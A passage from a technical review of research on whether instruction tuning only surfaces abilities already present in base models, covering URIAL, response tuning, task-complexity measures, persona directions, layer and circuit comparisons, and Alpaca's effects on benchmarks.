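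The chat model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and warnings. The two models mostly agreed on the words that conveyed facts, and they differed mostly near the start of the answer. Lin and colleagues found similar results with two other tuned models, including Vicuna, which had only supervised tuning.

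This method makes the models look more alike than they are in use. The base model was always given the chat model's answer up to that point, so it never had to start an answer itself. On its own, it might have chosen a different first token and gone on to write a different answer. Even at 77.7% agreement, the base model's first choice differs from the chat model's at about 22 tokens in a 100-token answer.

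Lin and colleagues therefore also tested whether a base model could write good answers without tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every request. The text contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples, whose answers address the question in a friendly tone, give details (often as a numbered list) and end with a summary. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the model's answers to 800 ordinary requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

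| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Template without examples | 3.05 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B | Examples with plain answers | 3.32 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.22 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Tuned by Meta | 4.10 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.57 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Tuned by Mistral | 4.36 | 155 |

With a fixed prompt, both base models scored as well as their makers' tuned versions or slightly better. Vicuna, another tuned Llama-2-7B, still scored higher than URIAL, at 4.43. The style of the examples mattered a great deal, since examples with plain answers raised the score by only 0.27. But URIAL's answers were also more than twice as long as those produced with plain examples, and Lin and colleagues did not correct for GPT-4's tendency to rate longer answers higher. They also say that tuning may still be necessary for programming,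 mathematics and agents.

Individual words can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a base model wrote the answers, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's most probable next token had a low probability. A few of these words were enough to steer the base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of tuned models. However, the tuned model supplied them where the base model was least certain, so they may have determined much of each answer.

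### Tuning on answers alone

URIAL still shows the model requests paired with answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed this pairing with response tuning, which keeps LIMA's answers and the prompt template but leaves the instruction blank. They trained with the usual loss on answer tokens, so the model learned what answers look like without training on which answer belongs to which request.

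They used length-corrected AlpacaEval to compare each model with the same base model tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, and the untuned model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, an open model from early 2024, the response-tuned version won 43.7% and the untuned version 4.7%. Training with the instructions therefore gave better results, but training on the responses alone produced most of the improvement.

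Some of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, which could have given the model a clue to the missing request. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of the answers do this. When they removed most of the restatements and repeated the test on OLMo, the win rate was still 43.3%.

Their explanation is that a base model can already match requests with answers. To test it, they drew two random instruction and answer pairs from the Alpaca data and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the first instruction's own answer than to the other one:

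p(answer | instruction) > p(other answer | instruction)

Tuning did not improve how often the models ranked the right answer higher. Untuned Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the version tuned on LIMA. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Guessing would be right half the time.

A model can pass this test and still not answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ to the recipe, 10⁻⁹⁰ to an unrelated letter of complaint, and 10⁻²⁰ to a list of further recipe requests. It ranks the recipe far above the letter, but it will write the list. Response tuning makes answers of every kind more probable. Once the recipe and the letter are both more probable than the list, the model writes the recipe, because it learned in pretraining to rank the recipe above the letter.

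Two random Alpaca answers are usually about different subjects, so a model can often pass the matching test by topic, without being able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. But as defined, the test compares the probabilities of whole answers, and a long answer has a lower probability because it has more tokens. If the right answer is long and the other is two words, the model may fail for that reason alone. The scores of about 80% therefore probably understate how well the models match topics.

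### Poems, chess and three rules

Response tuning still shows a model good answers on many subjects. Hewitt and colleagues next tuned the two base models on single narrow tasks, this time with the instructions included, and tested them on the same general requests. The table gives win rates against the LIMA-tuned version of each model.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
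| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only to write poems from their titles explained in prose how US states got their names. A model tuned on mathematics problems also gave ordinary answers to most requests, but it often ended them with four hash marks and a number, as its training answers did. The closer a request was to a mathematics problem, the more the reply resembled the training data.

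Tuning on chess games had no such effect, and the models answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games nearly always open with one of a few moves, so the first tokens are very easy to predict. Another possible reason is that the other four datasets contain text someone might write in reply to a person, while a bare list of moves is unlike an answer to almost any request.

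Even the best of these models lost at least two thirds of its comparisons with a model tuned on suitable data. But they did answer, which suggests that many different changes can shift a base model from continuing requests to answering them.

To find out how simple such a change can be, Hewitt and colleagues wrote one by hand. A low count of changed tokens doesn't settle this. They point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and finding the other 5% could still be very hard. Their adapter leaves the weights of Llama-2-7B alone and multiplies its probabilities by those from a set of rules:

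p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules give each token a score, and adding 4 to a score, for example, multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by e⁴, or about 55. There are three rules:

- The end-of-sequence token gains a little more score with every token of the answer.
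- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change in score at every position. The rule makes "I", "We" and the angle brackets of the prompt template less likely, for instance.
- Any token that has already appeared in the answer loses some score.

With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of its comparisons, slightly more than the poetry model. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule for stopping, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and 16.3% without the fixed changes. None of the rules depends on the instruction, so any connection between the request and the answer came from the base model.

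The rules contain some human knowledge of how base models fail, because Hewitt and colleagues adjusted them by hand using a separate set of requests. The answers were also often weak. For example, the model gave general facts about the country when asked how US states got their names.

### Where more data keeps helping

AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday requests, for which fluency and the right form contribute a lot to the score. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right and wrong answers. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Performance kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples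 would multiply the score by about 1.6. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no score can pass 100%, but the results suggest that models need more than a few examples for these tasks.

They also sorted the mistakes of Llama-3 models by type, with GPT-4o as the grader. Formatting mistakes fell to a low level after 100 examples and then hardly changed, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew.

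A comparison with LIMA shows how preference tests can miss this. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%, but GPT-4o chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o chose the more accurate model's answer 57% of the time and the other model's 20%.

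These results contradict the prediction that a small dataset is enough for any task. They are weaker evidence against the claim that capabilities come from pretraining, because practice on mathematics problems might only help a model use an ability it already has more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes, from work on individual tokens, that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier studies suggested.

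A recent experiment separates form from reasoning more sharply. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tuned OLMo-2-1B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 35.0% of problems with reinforcement learning alone, 60.7% when first tuned on correct solutions, and 69.3% when first tuned on just eight three-line examples with the right layout but wrong sums.

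The eight wrong examples can't have taught any arithmetic, so they must have helped by teaching the layout. Eight examples with correct sums led to a lower accuracy, 60.9%, but chance may account for much of the difference, since there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should work better. The supervised stage also affected reasoning when no reinforcement learning followed it. Accuracy was then 43.6% after training on correct solutions and 13.8% when all the solutions contained errors.

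### Measuring the hypothesis by program length

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or a "small" set of examples, so the same result can count for or against the hypothesis. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues proposed a quantitative definition in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

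They define a task as a range of inputs, with a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it must handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task when it can also use a model with weights θ, not counting the size of the model. The hypothesis is that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ | θ) given a pretrained model.

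Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. The first contained a prompt with a few examples, the second contained training data for tuning the model before it answers, and the third contained the weights of a LoRA adapter. They used the model to compress the prompts and the training data, so text the model predicts well takes up little space. Short programs with prompts gave modest gains, those with training data did better at medium lengths, and those with adapters scored highest.

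They tested instruction following with IFEval. The pretrained models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, reached their best scores with programs of little more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Olmo3 7B's best score was 68.5%. A copy with random weights reached 26.6% with the same methods, presumably because even meaningless text can satisfy a rule such as avoiding a certain word.

The original Alpaca data would be about as small by this measure. If we assume that a base model's loss on the dataset's 4.4 million tokens averages 1.5 nats (about 2.2 bits) per token, the whole set would take about 1.2 megabytes. LLaMA-7B's weights take up over 10,000 times as much space.

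Post-training raised the best scores and shortened the programs needed to reach them. SmolLM3's best score on IFEval went from 49.6% to 70.5%. Pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 25 million bits to reach its maximum, while the post-trained models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. In these terms, pretraining makes a high score possible, and post-training lets a very short program reach it. But the developers of both models had included training data for IFEval in post-training, so some of this effect may come from practice on the test format.

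Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a task's complexity depends on the score to be reached. A program of 4,358 bits, shorter than many emails, brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems, while none of the pretrained models scored above 29.6% without help. Reaching the highest possible score may take far more information, so performance can keep rising with more data even if the first large gain requires little.

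This resolves much of the conflict, but the definition doesn't say how short the program or how high the score must be, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to set those limits. The hypothesis therefore becomes a matter of degree, and critics can accept every measurement and still argue that the remaining gains are the important ones.

### Assistant characters in base models

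If tuning mostly selects behaviour that a base model can already produce, something like the assistant should exist before tuning. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory of this kind, pretraining produces a model that can write as many different characters, and later training selects one of them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) looked for the assistant character in the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They used the tuned versions to calculate a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the default assistant from other roles. They then shifted the base models' activity in that direction and had the models complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant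 character comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that its identity as an AI is added later.

Such characters may appear very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found usable directions for traits such as rudeness and flattery within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. Directions from early snapshots still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. None of the four traits they studied was helpfulness, so the results support the general theory more than any claim about the assistant itself.

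Developers trained these three base models after ChatGPT's release, so some of the assistant's character could have come from text written by chatbots.

### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Some of this text arrives by accident, when web pages quote chatbots. An online essay, *Selection pressures on LM personas*, reports that Sydney, the character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, turns up in LLaMA models. Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the makers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write part of it. Hewitt and colleagues note that including instruction data in pretraining is becoming common.

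There is indirect evidence that such text could make a base model answer more readily. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) cut 80,000 web texts partway through and had a chat model write the rest. None of the texts was meant as an instruction. They tuned base models on the results and tested the models on MT-Bench. The scores are below.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
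|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Original web texts | 3.82 | 3.57 |
| Texts completed by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.93 | not tested |
| Texts completed by GPT-4 Turbo | 5.12 | 7.29 |

The original texts didn't help, so the gain came from the chat models' writing. Mistral-7B scored higher after training on 10,000 of these completions (6.75) than on the full Alpaca set (5.67). But fine-tuning on only chatbot text is a much stronger treatment than mixing a little of it into trillions of tokens.

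Comparisons of old and new base models are hard to interpret. In the same tests, untuned Llama-3-8B scored 5.50, well above Llama-2-7B. Chatbot text in the pretraining data could explain this, but Llama 3 also had far more pretraining, and Xie and colleagues used a different prompt template for it. The much larger Llama-3-70B scored only 2.71 without tuning, so these scores are a poor measure of how readily base models answer in general.

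Recent base models still differ from tuned ones in important ways. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* measured how often models changed their answers because of a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong option. In four of the five pairs tested, the base model did so only 0.2% to 4% as often as its tuned version. Any chatbot text in the pretraining data of these base models had not given them this habit.

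LLaMA-1 and Pythia allow a cleaner test of what a small dataset can do, because all or nearly all of their pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Alpaca and the Pythia models tuned on 10,000 conversations show that both still respond strongly to tuning. LIMA's 1,000 examples also worked on a LLaMA-1 model. A base model therefore doesn't need chatbot text in its pretraining for a small dataset to work. Measuring how much such text helps would require tuning two models on the same few examples, where the models differ only in whether their pretraining included it.

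## What changes inside the network

If fine-tuning mainly brings out what a base model can already do, most of the network's internal workings should stay the same. Researchers can check this by comparing the two models part by part, because the tuned model starts as an exact copy of the base model.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step has 32 heads, and each head sets how much a token draws on each earlier token. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. After every layer, the network represents each token by 4,096 numbers, called activations.

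There are four common ways to compare the two models:

- Attention patterns: give both models the same text and compare how strongly each token attends to earlier ones.
- Weights: subtract one model's weights from the other's and measure the size of the difference in each layer.
- Activations: give both models the same text and measure how similar their activations are, layer by layer.
- Interventions: copy some activations from one run into another, or from one model into the other, and see how the output changes.

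Researchers can show directly that a part of the network affects the answer only by intervening on it, because the size of a change in weights or attention may not reflect its effect on the answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shadow-FT* that the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model have highly similar weights but can behave very differently.

### The influence of instruction words

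In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether tuning gives the words of an instruction more influence over the answer. They compared LLaMA with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral-7B with its developer's tuned version. Neither tuned model was trained on Alpaca data.

They defined a prompt token's influence on an answer token as the fall in the answer token's probability when the prompt token is missing:

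influence(x, y) = p(y | earlier text) − p(y | earlier text without x)

They estimated this from gradients, which avoids running the model again for every pair of tokens. They then rescaled the scores for each answer token to a maximum of 10 and set those of 7 or less to zero. For each prompt token, they combined its remaining scores s₁, s₂ and so on into one number:

density = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …)^(1/4)

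A prompt token that influences one answer token has a density of 1, and one that influences 16 answer tokens equally has a density of 8. Density is therefore high when a word influences tokens throughout the answer. The table gives the average density of the instruction words in three sets of test prompts, adjusted so that different prompts are comparable.

| Test prompts | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, instruction not followed |
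|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.93 |

Instruction words had more influence on Vicuna's answers than on LLaMA's, and more when Vicuna gave a relevant answer than when it didn't. But each model was scored on its own answers. If LLaMA rambles, the instruction will have little influence on most of its words, so its low score may only be another sign that it failed to answer. On two of the three datasets, LLaMA's average score was almost the same as Vicuna's average on the answers where it failed. Scoring both models on the same answers would have been a better test of what tuning changed.

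Wu, Yao and colleagues also listed the pairs of words that each attention head's weights link most strongly, and checked whether tuning had added pairs containing instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify". Among heads in LLaMA's lowest eight layers whose number of pairs for a verb had changed, an average of 66% gained pairs for an instruction verb, compared with 50% for other common verbs. In the higher layers, the difference could be due to chance.

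Researchers found the main directions in the weights of the feed-forward layers and had ChatGPT describe the words closest to each. After fine-tuning, the share of directions useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, and the share useful for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. The researchers interpret this as pretrained knowledge shifting towards users' tasks, with some forgetting of other languages. The evidence for both claims is weak because the changes are only one or two percentage points and depend on ChatGPT's labels.

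### Attention in LLaMA and Alpaca

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA at four sizes with Alpaca and Vicuna at 7B and 13B. Stanford had released only the 7B Alpaca, so Gao and colleagues trained the 13B version with Stanford's data and method.

The researchers fed the models five English science articles one sentence at a time and averaged the attention over all the heads in each layer. They counted a change in attention as large if it exceeded the difference between two versions of Vicuna 13B whose training differed only in minor details. Tuning LLaMA on Alpaca data produced a smaller change than this at both 7B and 13B, as did the tuning that produced Vicuna 7B. Only Vicuna 13B differed from LLaMA by more than the threshold. Increasing the model size from 7B to 13B caused a large change in all three families (LLaMA,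 Alpaca and Vicuna).

Tuning therefore changed attention much less than size did. But Alpaca-7B starts from LLaMA-7B's weights, while Meta trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B separately, so attention in the two LLaMA models would probably differ somewhat even if size had no effect. Averaging over heads can also hide a large change in a few of them.

The most direct evidence of how Alpaca data change attention comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who put a request to translate or paraphrase in front of each sentence. The request changed how all the models, including untuned LLaMA, attended to the sentence itself. In LLaMA the effect shrank in the deeper layers, while in Alpaca and Vicuna it grew there. Five random words in front of the sentence did not produce this difference. So LLaMA already responded to instructions, and tuning extended the response into layers closer to the output.

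They also tested how well each model's attention predicted the eye movements of people reading the same articles. A score of 100% means the attention predicts a reader's eye movements as well as the average of that reader's group does. For native English speakers, LLaMA-7B scored 53.0%, Alpaca-7B 52.5% and LLaMA-65B 64.1%. Tuning also made the 7B model slightly worse at predicting the articles' text, raising its loss by about 10%. Both results are consistent with tuning making only a small change to how the network processes text.

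### A price comparison inside Alpaca-7B

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, looked for a specific algorithm in Alpaca-7B. They told the model to say yes if a price lay between two amounts and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. An obvious way to do this is to check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answer yes if both are true.

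They tested this idea by swapping activations between two prompts. In one example, the first prompt has a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and a price of $1.50, and the second has a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and a price of $9.50. The right answer to both is no, since the first price is too low and the second too high. If the researchers copy only the result of the lower-limit check from the second prompt into the first, the first price then counts as above the lower limit and below the upper one, so the model's answer should change to yes.

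A check may not correspond to any one of the 4,096 numbers, so the researchers trained a search procedure to find combinations of numbers that represent it, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They then counted how often a swap on new prompts produced the answer the algorithm predicts.

| Proposed algorithm | Best match with the model |
|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, with the rest left open | 90% |
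| Check both limits | 86% |
| Measure the distance from the middle of the range | 70% |
| Store the range as a single item | 72% |

Random combinations of activations gave about 50% for the two algorithms with limit checks and 60% for the other two. The checks were clearest around layer 10, shortly after the price in the prompt, and the information later reached the final token, where the model produces its answer. The match held at 83% with irrelevant sentences before the prompt, and also with "True" or "False" as the answers instead of yes or no. For a single pair of limits, a combination learned on one price range worked equally well on another.

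This is good evidence that Alpaca-7B uses the two checks, but Wu, Geiger and colleagues don't report the same test on the pretrained LLaMA-7B. Their control was a LLaMA-7B with random weights. The search procedure reached a match of up to 69% on this control, but the match fell to zero when they varied the prompts. This shows that the robust match in Alpaca isn't an accident of searching a very large network, but not whether the algorithm came from pretraining or from the Alpaca data.

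Pretraining is the more likely source, because the Alpaca records are mostly general requests and probably contain little practice at comparing amounts. Running the search on LLaMA-7B, with worked examples in the prompt to get yes-or-no answers, could settle the question.

### Circuits that LLaMA-7B already had

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) makes such a before-and-after comparison, but for a different task and different tuning data. It compares LLaMA-7B with Vicuna-7B and two models tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B (with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (with full fine-tuning). Each model read a description of seven boxes and their contents, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and then had to complete "Box F contains the".

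They first looked for a circuit in LLaMA-7B, meaning a small set of parts that can do the task by themselves. They replaced activations along particular paths with those from an unrelated prompt and noted which replacements most reduced the probability of the right answer. They found 72 attention heads this way, about 7% of the total. Some of these heads find the right object's position in the text, others pass that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to fetch the object.

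Next, they kept those 72 heads in each model, replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, and left the feed-forward steps in place.

| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | ShareGPT conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

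Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. Vicuna's tuning on conversations left both the circuit and the accuracy almost unchanged. Arithmetic tuning made the same 72 heads perform better, but this explained only part of the gain in accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat separately, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The extra heads had the same functions as the original ones.

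The researchers also copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA-7B, which raised its accuracy to the tuned models' level. The untuned parts of LLaMA could therefore use what the tuned heads produced, which would be unlikely if tuning had built a new mechanism that encoded the information differently.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms and does not fundamentally alter them. That describes the arithmetic models fairly well, although more than doubling the number of heads is a considerable enhancement. They note that they studied only one task and three tuned models. LLaMA could already do that task by continuing text, so the results don't explain why Vicuna answers requests when LLaMA doesn't.

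### A thousand tuned models

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) covered many more models in less detail. The team trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets that included Alpaca, LIMA, FLAN, and mathematics and programming data. Most runs used 1,000 examples, and the main results cover ten of the base models.

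The best predictor of improvement was the base model's perplexity on the training data. Datasets with lower perplexity, meaning text the base model could already predict more easily, tended to bring larger gains. Similarity in subject between the training data and the test was a weaker predictor. The perplexity result fits the view that tuning works by making existing behaviour more likely. With only ten datasets, though, some other feature that varies with perplexity, such as who wrote the answers, could explain the gains.

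Harada and colleagues also compared 757 of the tuned models by the probabilities they gave to text from the same 1,950 test questions. On a map of these results, models clustered by base model and hardly at all by which of ten quite different datasets they were trained on. Models tuned with LoRA lay close to those tuned with full fine-tuning. During training, models that started from the same base but used different datasets moved towards a common region.

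Finally, they found that the weights changed most in the layers near the output, but the size of the change correlated most strongly with a model's improvement about 60% of the way from input to output. At about the same depth, the activations for the training texts began to vary along more independent directions than they had before tuning. These are correlations, so a useful dataset might cause both the improvement and the mid-layer changes without one leading to the other. The layer results also pool all the datasets, so the effect of Alpaca alone could be different.

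### Which layers matter

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions with OLMo2 models from 1B to 32B and with Mistral-7B. It compared each base model with the developer's own supervised version, so the results don't concern Alpaca data. In the 32B model, the similarity score between the two versions' activations (1 means the same structure) stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers tuned the 13B model themselves, the weights in the final layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

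A probable reason is that the last layers turn the network's internal representation into a choice of token. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried to read the next token directly from the 32B model's intermediate layers, their predictions from the first 50 layers were right less than 5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% on MMLU text within the last 14 layers. If tuning mostly changes which words a model prefers, much of the adjustment could happen in those last layers.

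Zhao, Gong and colleagues nevertheless got poor results from training only the final layers. They divided each model into five blocks of layers and put LoRA adapters on different blocks, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On GSM8K, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with adapters on its best block and 28% with adapters throughout. The gains for the 13B and 32B models were only three points, and the researchers picked the best of several arrangements after seeing the scores.

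Swapping blocks of layers between base and tuned models had tiny effects. On MMLU, for example, putting tuned middle layers into the 13B base model raised accuracy by 0.3 points, and doing the same with the last fifth of the layers lowered it by 0.2 points. Differences this small could easily be noise. MMLU is also a poor test of what needs explaining, which is why the tuned model answers requests.

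In both studies, the largest changes are near the output but the middle layers matter more for benchmark scores. The studies differ on which middle layers matter most. Harada and colleagues put the peak at 60% of the depth. In the other study, the best block in OLMo2-7B was the second of five, which is 20% to 40% of the depth if the blocks are counted from the input, as the main text implies. The paper also calls this block "upper-middle", so its labelling may be inconsistent.

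The attention studies found changes in other layers again. Wu, Yao and colleagues found new links for instruction verbs mainly in the lowest quarter of LLaMA, while Gao and colleagues found that tuning increased the response to instructions in the deeper layers. These results can all be true, since a network might recognise a request in its lower layers, work out the content of the answer in the middle and choose the wording near the end, with tuning adjusting each stage. No study here tested that whole account with interventions, so the evidence does not show that instruction following is located in particular layers.

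### How much of the old machinery remains

Together, the results suggest that tuning reuses the base model's circuits more than it replaces them. The strongest support comes from the box task, where LLaMA's circuit survived three kinds of tuning and still worked with activations taken from the tuned models. In the arithmetic models, however, tuning also brought over a hundred more heads into use, so reuse doesn't account for every change. How much a network changes probably depends on whether the training data require a skill that the base model lacks or has only weakly.

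There is less evidence for Alpaca data. LLaMA's average attention changed little, and its existing response to instructions extended into deeper layers. The price-comparison algorithm explains how Alpaca-7B does one task, but not when the model learned the method. Alpaca was only one of ten datasets in the study of over a thousand models, and the circuit comparison didn't use it.

None of these experiments identifies the change that makes LLaMA-7B answer a question instead of writing more questions. Researchers could look for it with the method Prakash and colleagues used on the box task. They would copy activations from Alpaca-7B into LLaMA-7B, one group of heads at a time, and see which groups are enough to make the base model answer and stop.

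## What happens to knowledge, reasoning and accuracy

Tuning on Alpaca data makes LLaMA answer questions, but it adds little to what the model knows and may make it worse at some tasks. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B on the same benchmarks before and after tuning it on Alpaca data, and ran most of the tests in two ways.

| Test | Setting | LLaMA-13B | After Alpaca tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
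| MMLU | No examples in the prompt | 42.3 | 45.0 |
| MMLU | Five examples | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning written out | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| GSM8K | Answer only | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| BBH | Reasoning written out | 39.3 | 36.6 |
| BBH | Answer only | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| TyDiQA | With a passage containing the answer | 43.2 | 31.1 |
| TyDiQA | Without a passage | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| HumanEval | Ten attempts | 28.6 | 29.9 |
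| HumanEval | One attempt | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers both truthful and informative | 23.6 | 39.8 |

Some of these changes are too small to support firm conclusions. The GSM8K scores come from a sample of 200 problems, of which the base model solved 29 and the tuned model solved 19, a difference that could be chance. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the tuned model scored higher than the base model with ten attempts per problem but lower with one.

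### Higher scores without new knowledge

To score on a multiple-choice test, a model has to know the answer and give it in the expected form. Examples in the prompt can show the model that form. With five examples, the 13B model's gain on MMLU from Alpaca tuning shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.5, so most of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format.

The 7B model's MMLU score, by contrast, rose from 31.5% to 41.6% without examples in the prompt, and still rose from 33.8% to 40.0% with five. Alpaca's general requests are unlikely to contain enough exam material to explain a six-point gain. The tuning may have helped the smaller model use knowledge it already had, for instance by making it better at matching an answer to its letter, but the experiment can't confirm this.

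TruthfulQA shows the largest gain. The paper gives LLaMA-13B's starting score as 23.6% in one table and 26.2% in another, apparently because it swaps the 7B and 13B models, but the gain is large either way. Layout probably doesn't explain the gain, since every prompt already included six sample questions with answers.

A model can also look truthful by declining to answer, so the main score requires answers to be informative too. Alpaca didn't gain this way, because 99.9% of its answers were informative. The version tuned on GPT-4's answers reached 56.7%, but only 87.5% of its answers were informative, so it was probably more evasive.

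TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, which some of the web pages used in pretraining repeat and others correct. Tuning may simply make the model write more like the pages that correct them. That would not stop it from making up facts about obscure subjects, which TruthfulQA hardly tests.

### Why reasoning and multilingual scores can fall

Wang, Ivison and colleagues attribute the losses to forgetting. Many of the twelve datasets they tested contain little written-out reasoning and little non-English text, so training on them may weaken the base model's abilities in these areas. Six of the twelve lowered the 13B model's score on GSM8K, and eight lowered its score on TyDiQA.

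The results from the two GSM8K settings fit this explanation. Alpaca tuning did not change the score when the model gave only the final answer, but lowered it when the model wrote out its reasoning. We would expect this pattern if training on short answers had weakened the model's habit of working step by step without affecting its arithmetic. The evidence is weak, though, because the test used only 200 problems.

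Forgetting explains the TyDiQA result less well. OpenAssistant has conversations in many languages, yet tuning on it lowered the score from 43.2 to 33.4. Three academic datasets with short answers raised the score, to as much as 50.2. GPT4-Alpaca, whose answers are much longer, lowered it to 23.5.

The scoring may explain part of the fall. TyDiQA uses F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that the model gave. Suppose the reference is "Lake Victoria" and the model writes a correct ten-word sentence that includes it. The shares are 0.2 and 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33. A model that has learned to answer in sentences would therefore lose points even if it had not forgotten any language. Counting how often the right answer appears anywhere in the reply would show how much of the fall is due to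 scoring.

### The false promise of imitation

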